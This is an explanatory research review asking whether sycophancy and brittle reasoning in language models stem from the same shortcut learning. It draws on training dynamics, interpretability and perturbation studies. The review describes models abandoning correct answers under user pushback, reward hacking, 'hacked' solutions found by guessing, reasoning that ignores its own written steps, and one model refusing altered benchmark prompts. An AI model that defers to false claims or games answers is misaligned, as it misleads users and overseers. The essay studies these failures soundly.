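# Sycophancy and brittle reasoning in language models: do they share a cause?

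## The two failures and three meanings of "the same cause"

Large language models are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word of a text and then train further to answer questions as assistants. Researchers have studied two of their failures extensively. A model may drop a correct answer because the user states a wrong one, which is called sycophancy. A model may also fail on a problem that differs only slightly from problems it solves. One hypothesis is that the two failures have the same cause: the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that predicts the right output on the training data but fails when the data change.

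An invented example shows both failures. A shop opens with 40 apples, sells 15 and takes a delivery of 10. How many apples does it have at closing time? When the user asks only this, the model correctly answers 35. If the user forgets the delivery and adds "I think it's 25", the model answers 25. If the user offers no guess but the question mentions that 5 of the delivered apples are smaller than usual, the model subtracts them and answers 30. The correct answer is 35 in every version, and the model can work it out when nothing is added. The guess and the remark about small apples are both cues, which are additions to a prompt that suggest an answer without good grounds.

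### What counts as each failure

Sycophantic agreement means that a model endorses a user's false claim that it would reject if the user had not made it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write this as y = c ≠ y*, where c is the user's claim, y is the model's answer and y* is the truth. If the model agrees with a correct claim, y = c = y*, and the agreement is genuine. A model that cannot work out the answer might also give the user's wrong one, so they keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

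The pressure can also come after the answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, let a model answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then have the user falsely claim that the answer is wrong, for instance with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They use 11 such challenges of varying force, each on 1,000 questions, and count how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

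All of this concerns giving way on facts that someone can check. The word "sycophancy" also covers praise and emotional validation, which means endorsing a user's feelings whether or not the situation warrants it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is about whether a model adopts a position, from praise, which is about how favourably it rates the position or the person. The comparison with reasoning errors leaves out both praise and validation. Researchers doubt that the label covers one thing. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that one benchmark ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another ranked it as the least. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have separate directions inside the models they studied. Giving way on checkable facts is the least disputed sense of the word. When Ye and colleagues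 asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours, the experts rated dropping a correct position after pushback as the most sycophantic.

Brittle reasoning means that a model solves familiar problems but fails on altered or unfamiliar ones that need the same or simpler logic. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates outright poor performance from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable, and only the unstable kind is brittle. The usual test is a perturbed problem, which is a known problem with its surface details or one of its conditions rewritten.

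Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In a well-known puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts leave different remainders when divided by 3, and each meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different. A one-colour island would need two counts of zero, which have the same remainder. Malek and colleagues then changed 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can obviously pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles did poorly on such trivial versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution.

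That alone might mean the models could not handle the easy logic. The researchers also wrote versions with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the trivial versions that resembled the famous puzzles, so memory of the originals must explain at least part of the failure.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and results have changed since. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical text changes to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The frontier models could mostly still solve the problems, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested three widely used models and found that changing a name or writing "$5" as "5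 dollars" flipped the answer on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems. The effect also depends on the kind of change. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), all four models got worse when their inputs were altered, but the stronger ones handled rewordings that kept the meaning.

By contrast, a user's wrong answer still influences some of the newest models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models frequently shifted towards a wrong option that the prompt endorsed, including when the endorsement came from the user. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish that one failure has persisted longer than the other.

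### How developers train an assistant

Much of the argument depends on when in training each failure appears. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, followed by rambling text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

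Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next: the model trains on example prompts with model answers and picks up the format of a helpful reply. Preference training then uses comparisons. A person or another model looks at two responses and marks the better one. Developers often train a separate reward model on these comparisons, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ is

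σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has a probability of about 0.88. Training then pushes the assistant towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

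The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. If the checker works, a judge's preference for agreement cannot affect the score.

In practice, the training stages are less distinct. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the models in *Olmo 3* on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code, before SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Midtraining deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base models had already been trained on the kind of text an assistant produces. The team released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage, which other researchers can use to find out when a behaviour first appears.

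### Activations, directions, steering and ablation

Some of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, so researchers can check whether the points for one behaviour lie apart from the points for another.

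A direction is a vector in that space that separates two behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute the direction, w, by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. If the space had only two dimensions and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for the rest, w would be (2, 0).

Steering means adding a multiple α of that vector to an activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. Ablation means removing something and seeing what stops working. Ablating the direction in the toy example sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). Researchers also ablate single weights or whole components. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a related method, activation patching, which runs the model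 on a corrupted input, copies in one layer's activations from a clean run, and checks whether the clean output returns. If it does, that layer matters for the behaviour.

The interventions are needed because a direction can separate two behaviours perfectly well without having any part in producing them.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

"The same cause" can mean at least three things, and people who defend the hypothesis do not always say which.

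The statistical reading is that both failures arise because training data let a model predict the right output from a spurious feature, one that accompanies the right output in training without making it right. Suppose that users who offer a guess in the training conversations are usually correct. Repeating the guess then does nearly as well as working out the sum. Working out the sum is the intended rule, meaning the one that the designers wanted and that keeps working when surface features change. Suppose also that school word problems seldom contain a number that the solution does not need. Using every number in the text then does nearly as well as reading the question. Repeating the guess and using every number both fail under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. The first gives 25 apples when the user forgets the delivery, and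 the second gives 30 when the text mentions small apples.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come close to saying this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They class shortcut learning, sycophancy and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) as forms of underspecification, meaning that the training objective does not settle how the model should solve the task. Training only follows the error, so it does not favor either of two features that reduce the error equally well. This is a framing, though, and their language model experiments cover sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful outputs, not perturbed reasoning problems.

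If the statistical reading is right, each failure should shrink when developers break the correlation behind it in the training data. Work on reward models already treats agreement as a spurious correlate. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and sycophantic bias as examples of spurious attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a dataset that varies how strongly agreement correlates with correctness. On that dataset, a plain reward model had a worst-case accuracy of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for random scores. Both papers bear only on agreement, so the hypothesis needs separate evidence for brittle reasoning.

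The training reading is that both failures come from the same training stages and signals. If so, both should appear at the same checkpoints, and a change to one stage that affects one failure should also affect the other. In at least one model, sycophantic agreement increases at a fairly clear point. Blank and colleagues measured a rate of 12% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the rate stayed about the same through the last stage. Most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues (88.7%) also named preference learning as the primary cause of sycophancy. The training reading is hard to defend if brittle reasoning is already present in base models, before any training on preference comparisons.

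The machinery reading is that both failures depend on the same internal components. If so, subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement should also reduce errors on perturbed problems, and ablating the components behind one failure should reduce the other, while the model's ordinary abilities stay intact. Even a joint effect would not be conclusive, because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a coarsely defined direction can shift several behaviours at once even though each has its own direction.

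The statistical reading can be true while the other two are false. A model might learn to use every number from textbook problems during pretraining, then learn to repeat the user's guess from preference comparisons months later, and the two rules might sit in different parts of the network. Both would still be shortcuts, but removing one would not fix the other. Either of the training and machinery readings can also be true without the other. One training stage can build two separate mechanisms, and one component, such as one that copies a likely answer from the prompt, could contribute to both failures even if they appeared at different stages of training.

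The readings also differ in how easy they are to refute. The statistical reading is the easiest to defend, because almost any error on unfamiliar data fits it if one describes the data loosely enough. That also makes it the least useful for repairing a model. The machinery reading is the easiest to refute, and it is the one under which a single repair could fix both faults.

### Rival explanations

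Agreement may be approval-seeking that the training signal rewards, rather than a shortcut. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters who favour agreement can produce a reward that favours it too, so agreeing still scores well in cases where a shortcut should fail. Alternatively, models may give too much weight to information in the prompt, whoever supplies it, which is how Shapira, Cheng and Orgad interpret sycophantic agreement. Some reasoning failures are due to lack of ability. Malek and colleagues note that small errors accumulate over long tasks. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 100-step problem without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

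## How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

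At least three rules sort the training pictures correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass the usual check, in which developers test on a randomly held-back part of the data. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures can distinguish the rules. Pixel counting fails when sizes are random, and the position rule fails when the shapes appear in new positions. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that does well on held-out data of the same kind but fails on data of a different kind.

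The data make a shortcut possible, but whether a network learns it also depends on the network's architecture, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used the position rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

### Why the easy rule tends to win

Psychologists knew a version of the problem long before neural networks. In 1904 a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but was picking up unconscious signals from its trainer. In machine learning, several lines of work came together around 2020. Researchers studied why networks tend to learn simple rules (simplicity bias) and why learning one feature can stop a network from learning another (gradient starvation). Work on underspecification made the broader point that many models can fit the training data equally well but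 behave differently in use. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing in 2022 that underspecification is pervasive across machine learning.

A small invented example shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose that each of 1,000 training cases has a label y, which is either +1 or −1. A simple feature s equals the label in 950 cases and has the opposite sign in the other 50. A harder feature h equals the label in all 1,000. The network gives each case the score

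f = a·s + b·h

and answers with the sign of f. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. The network can read s straight from the input but has to build h out of several parts of it, so b grows much more slowly than a.

A common loss for one case is ln(1 + e^−m), where the margin m = y·f is positive if the answer is right. The margin is a + b where the simple feature holds and b − a where it fails. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss, and each case's influence on them is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at the start, close to 0 once the network is confidently right, and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong.

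At the start, all 1,000 cases pull b upwards, with a total strength of 500. For a, 950 cases pull up and 50 pull down, which leaves 450. As a grows, the 950 cases pull less and less, and a stops growing when the two groups balance:

950/(1 + e^a) = 50/(1 + e^−a), so a = log 19 ≈ 2.94.

By then each of the 950 cases pulls with a strength of 0.05 and each of the 50 counterexamples with 0.95, so each group contributes 47.5. These contributions cancel out for *a* and add up to 95 for *b*, where the total pull is now less than a fifth of its initial value. Each counterexample's pull is near its maximum, but there are only 50 of them, and the other 950 cases now have very little pull.

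The table follows the network as b slowly grows, assuming that a settles at its new balance point each time.

| Stage | a | b | Average loss | Total pull on b | Accuracy where s holds | Accuracy where s fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 500 | chance | chance |
| Simple feature learned | 2.94 | 0 | 0.199 | 95 | 100% | 0% |
| Hard feature partly learned | 2.17 | 1 | 0.111 | 76 | 100% | 0% |
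| Hard feature ahead | 1.57 | 3 | 0.021 | 19 | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the network is right 95% of the time and the loss has fallen by 71%, although it has learned nothing about the intended rule. If training stops there, the network still gets all 50 counterexamples wrong, which is easy to miss from the overall accuracy alone.

A 95% correlation causes this only if the simple feature is also easier to learn. If b could grow as readily as a, it would stay ahead from the first step, because it starts with a pull of 500 against a's 450. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with two features: the simple one wins if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the simple and the intended feature and α is the share of cases in which the simple one is right. At α = 0.95, the simple feature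 needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the intended one.

Real networks behave much like the second row. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks one simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time and many harder ones that could each predict it perfectly. The two classes alternated in seven bands along each harder feature, so no single threshold could separate them. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, but 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. The networks had enough capacity and data to use the harder features, but the presence of the simple one kept them from doing so.

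The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later gave it a precise definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified, very wide network.

A network can reach low training loss while still relying on a shortcut, because it can memorise the cases where the shortcut fails. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 cases with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a feature that was always right, and 298 columns of random noise. They made the shortcut's values ten times larger so that the model would learn it faster. The model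 got every training case right, with a loss of around one billionth, by using the noise to fit the cases where the shortcut was wrong one by one. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%.

### What later theory kept and corrected

The claim that networks learn the shortcut first has held up well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves it for a two-layer network under ordinary training. In the problem studied, the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone helps predict it. A third input, the shortcut, matches the answer in all but a fraction λ of cases. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails. This happens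 even with enough data for the network to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent.

Their simulations show that the network can learn the intended rule later if the share of counterexamples is fixed. They also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the shortcut's contribution to the margin settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.94 when λ is 0.05, as in the worked example. The shortcut's weight settles at the square root of that, about 1.72. The intended feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). If it starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of training time when 5% of cases are counterexamples, and after about 59 when 1% are. Even then, the shortcut survives, with different neurons carrying the two rules. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise reports that networks retain spurious features after learning the intended one well. A model that handles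 counterexamples correctly may therefore still contain the shortcut, as in the last row of the table, where a = 1.57.

Explanations of why networks prefer shortcuts have changed. Puli and colleagues attributed the preference to gradient descent's tendency to maximise the smallest margin, which favours the shortcut because using a large-valued shortcut and some noise takes smaller weights than using the intended feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that the preference can remain when training controls the margins, so margin maximisation can't be the only cause. In their analysis, the variation among cases that share the shortcut also matters. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another view, that networks are already biased towards simple functions when their weights are random.

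Findings also differ on how randomness in training affects shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while the noise from small random batches favours intended features. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut also dominates when training uses batches, but only for large batches, so the two results need not conflict.

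More data can help a network learn the intended rule, within limits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, so a complex rule is preferred once it saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to describe the rule. In the worked example, correcting the simple rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per case. If the intended rule takes 200 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 700 cases. If the data contains no counterexamples to the simple rule, the intended rule is never preferred, however many cases there are.

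### A missing ability or an unused one

A model can fail because it cannot compute the intended rule, or because it can compute the rule but relies on something else. The networks in the second and third rows of the table get exactly the same cases wrong. If someone deleted s from the input, the network in the third row would get every case right, while the one in the second row would have no input it could use.

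Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this kind of test on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 91.9% when the background matched the bird in half of the training pictures, 73.8% when it matched in 95%, and 38.4% when it always matched. But when they replaced the background with plain grey at test time, all three models scored about 94%, so even the worst one could recognise the birds. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures without the correlation, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

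This partly corrected the impression Shah and colleagues had left that networks ignore the harder feature completely. But the Waterbirds models had already trained on a large general set of pictures, so they may have already learned a lot about birds. And in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), where an easy digit always matched a harder photograph in training, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to only 68%, against 88% for a model trained without the shortcut, so some of the ability to classify the photographs was probably missing. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates the two processes inside vision models. Earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature and later ones mostly lose the intended one, though neither process is confined to a single layer.

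Sycophantic agreement is by definition a case of reliance on a shortcut, since the model that says 25 apples after the user's guess can still work out 35. Brittle reasoning may be either reliance on a shortcut or a lack of ability. If a model subtracts the small apples but answers correctly when the remark about them is removed, it has the ability and isn't using it. A model that has memorised the solution to a famous puzzle may never have been able to do the logic.

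Steering can bring out a rule that the model already computes, but it can't supply one that the model lacks. This matters for any attempt to repair one failure through the other. If subtracting a direction for sycophancy leaves errors on perturbed problems unchanged, the two failures may have separate mechanisms, or the model may be unable to solve the problems.

### When to call something a shortcut

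A useful test has to be one that a proposed shortcut can fail. Three conditions do most of the work:

1. The model succeeds while the correlation holds.
2. It fails when someone breaks the correlation but keeps the right answer clear, and it makes the errors that the rule predicts.
3. Those errors become rarer when training includes more counterexamples.

Waterbirds meets all three conditions. In the apple problem, a model using every number would answer 30 when 5 of the apples are small. An answer of 33 would point to a different cause, perhaps difficulty processing a longer text. If training on problems with irrelevant numbers made no difference, the absence of such problems from the original training data would be a poor explanation for the error.

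A correlation in the training data does not always lead a model to learn a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on document questions when the preferred answer in training was always "no answer". Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on mathematics problems where correct solutions always contained a word such as "number". These scores do not rule out a shortcut on the mathematics problems, since a model can write "number" in every solution and still do the arithmetic.

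*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves that preference training can give weight to spurious features. It defines a feature as spurious if changing it, while keeping the quality of the response fixed, should not change people's preferences. Agreement may not meet this definition, because some people may prefer a response that agrees with them even when it is no better in any other way. If so, a model that agrees has learned what the raters wanted. Agreement is still spurious as a guide to the truth, since changing the user's guess does not change the number of apples.

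### The objection that all learning is correlation

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures shortcut bias by comparing a network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. When features are correlated, the optimal classifier may also use the less reliable one to some extent, so only reliance beyond that counts as shortcut bias. If any use of an imperfect feature counted, a sceptic could fairly object that networks learn nothing but correlations, and that calling sycophancy and brittle reasoning shortcuts means only that the model learned something and got it wrong.

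The experiments varied how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Networks could rely on the easier feature even when it was less predictive, and this bias grew with depth. In one test with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square each predicted the label, and the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less accurate predictor. Linear models were relatively unbiased. Puli and colleagues found a strong bias in a linear model, but that model had plenty of noise it could use to memorise the counterexamples.

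The same comparison applies to a user's guess. Suppose that a model's own answers are right 95% of the time, users' guesses are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one is right, the probability that the model is right is 0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), or about 83%. Deferring to the user would be a mistake even though users' guesses are usually right. If the model were right only 60% of the time, that probability would fall to about 27%, and deferring would be sensible.

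The objection holds when someone names the shortcut only after seeing the error, since some feature will always fit. "Repeat the guess" and "use every number" avoid this problem because each predicts a particular wrong answer in advance.

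## How far shortcuts explain reasoning failures on unfamiliar problems

A model that has memorised the solution to a famous puzzle will probably repeat it even when the puzzle has been changed so that the solution no longer applies. To test this, Malek and colleagues gave ten models 97 well-known puzzles, along with versions changed to make them trivially easy.

All ten models scored lower on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 lost the least, falling from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the most, falling from 79.4% to 17.5%. Four people checked eight models' solutions for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. For each model, roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers contained such material. OpenAI's o1 gave 39 wrong answers, of which 32 contained it and 22 were almost exact copies of the original solution. Some correct answers also relied on recall. For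 example, o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become the same colour, but its only reason was that the old proof of impossibility no longer worked. It missed the simple solution of pairing off the purple and yellow ones.

The reworded versions keep the easy logic but change the setting, so they show how much of the loss comes from resemblance to the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 64 puzzles that had a reworded version.

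| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Rewording restored 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o had lost, but only 9 of the 27 that o1 had lost. The o3 model lost no points on these puzzles. No model got more than 80% of the reworded versions right, even though the answers should have been obvious. Recall of the original puzzles can't explain all of these errors, unless the reworded versions still resembled the originals closely enough to trigger it.

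Song and colleagues describe a similar weakness as poor inhibitory control, a psychology term for sticking to a learned response after the context has changed. They attribute it partly to next-token training, which favours completing familiar patterns. Their explanation is an interpretation that fits the statistical reading but doesn't test it.

### Sentence structure and small rules of arithmetic

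Wording can also serve as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use sentence structure as a stand-in for subject matter. OLMo 2 models were fine-tuned on 21,606 statements about relations such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each relation had its own sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of statements correctly with the training wording, and 93% when antonyms reversed the meaning. Accuracy fell to 40% when a statement used a different relation's sentence structure.

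This shows that the models learned to use sentence structure, but not that they preferred it to meaning. Shaib and colleagues had deliberately kept the wording neutral, with phrases like "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so structure was one of the few clues to which relation a statement was about. A careful reader might have relied on it too. Structure alone was also not enough, since the 13-billion-parameter model got only 13% right when random words with the same parts of speech replaced the originals.

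Their tests of models without this special training are more informative, and the results vary. When classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with a familiar sentence structure and 48% with one borrowed from another task. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%.

A model's inner workings are easier to examine in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for good performance. Most of them followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such rules each slightly raise the score of the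 correct answer, 158, and together they usually give it the highest score. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

On average, more of these neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so the wrong answers did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong.

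This hardly counts as a shortcut in the sense of a rule built on a spurious feature. Falling between 150 and 180 is a real property of the right answer, both in training and afterwards. The model makes mistakes because its rules are imprecise, even when the correlations it learned in training still hold. The prompts also left no room for written working, and all numbers were at most 1,000, so the finding gives little evidence about a model that writes out a long calculation.

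### Perturbation tests of newer models

Much of the early evidence came from GSM-Symbolic (2024), which turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the numbers and clauses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that some of the resulting drops in accuracy exceeded 60%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports that other tests from 2024, which controlled for leaked questions, attributed part of the drop in accuracy to memorisation.

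Newer tests suggest that surface changes matter less on hard problems. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after the problem is changed. The organisers use seven kinds of change, such as rewording, typing errors and distracting text. One kind adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is to say there is no solution. An answer counts as fragile if any kind of change lowers accuracy by at least 25 points.

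Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found that a contradictory premise was the deciding change in 43% of cases on olympiad problems, while surface changes were decisive in 10% or less. These figures come from only seven problems. On the easier MATH benchmark, moving a problem to another domain was enough to make 86% of one 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers fragile. Whenever two models had a label for the same competition problem, the labels matched, so fragility seems to depend more on the problem than on the model.

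Ishraq and colleagues then gave two small models contradictory versions of problems from an American school contest. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. It could have made this error by recalling a memorised solution or by ignoring the added premise. If memory were responsible, models should miss more contradictions in familiar problems. Qwen3.5-4B did so slightly. The rank correlation between how unfamiliar a problem was and how often the model noticed the contradiction was 0.26. Among problems of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.14, which could be chance.

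Checking whether the premises are consistent is also an extra task, so these failures don't quite fit the definition of brittle reasoning, which requires the unfamiliar problem to use the same or simpler logic. They look more like accepting a false statement from a user.

Typing errors seem to cause failures for a different reason. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered about 91% of clean questions correctly in its standard mode. Its thinking mode was almost as accurate on clean text, but its accuracy fell by 14.7 points when the researchers added keyboard errors to a sample of 100 questions. The paper attributes this drop to how models split misspelt words into tokens, which would make it a problem with reading the question.

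Models can also reach correct answers through shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for answers that a model had guessed, found by searching or extrapolated from a few cases rather than derived. A panel of AI judges flagged 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1. On easy problems, the judges flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

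Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the judges missed 39% of the solutions that human experts had marked as hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the others. But with those error rates, the judges would overestimate the share of hacked solutions if the true share was below about 30%. The error rates may differ in other samples, though, because the experts' sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

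Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack also covers methods that would keep working on new problems. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaces the derivation they expected. But the matching product proves the answer is correct, and the same search would work for other products of six consecutive large primes.

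### When a model skips a step it has written

A model can write down a correct reasoning step and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this by training small transformers from scratch on chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and 18 − 19 = −1 becomes 96. The model learns to write the middle expression and then the answer. To test whether it uses the middle expression, the researchers replace the 18 with a random number. If the new number is 50, a model that works step by step answers 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips the step still answers 96.

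With error-free training data, the models worked step by step, even though they could have predicted the answer just as well from the original problem as from the middle expression. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, which here favoured the intended rule because one subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication followed by a subtraction.

In one experiment, errors in the data led the model to skip the middle step of its reasoning. A random replacement appeared in 10% of the middle steps and 1% of the problems. The model first worked step by step and reached about 90% accuracy. Then, for a period, it gave almost random answers whenever the problem and the middle step disagreed. Finally it learned to ignore the middle step, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. Skipping was the better rule for these data because the problems were more reliable than the written steps.

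Wang and colleagues also tested problems in which one number gives the answer away. These used arithmetic modulo 38, as in

(7 − 3) × 5 → 4 × 5 → 20

If the last factor is 0 instead of 5, the answer is 0 whatever the numbers in brackets are. If it is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. Wang and colleagues also included 2, although this only limits the answer to even numbers. The models' answers depended less on the middle step with these three factors, and the researchers conclude that shortcuts encourage models to skip reasoning.

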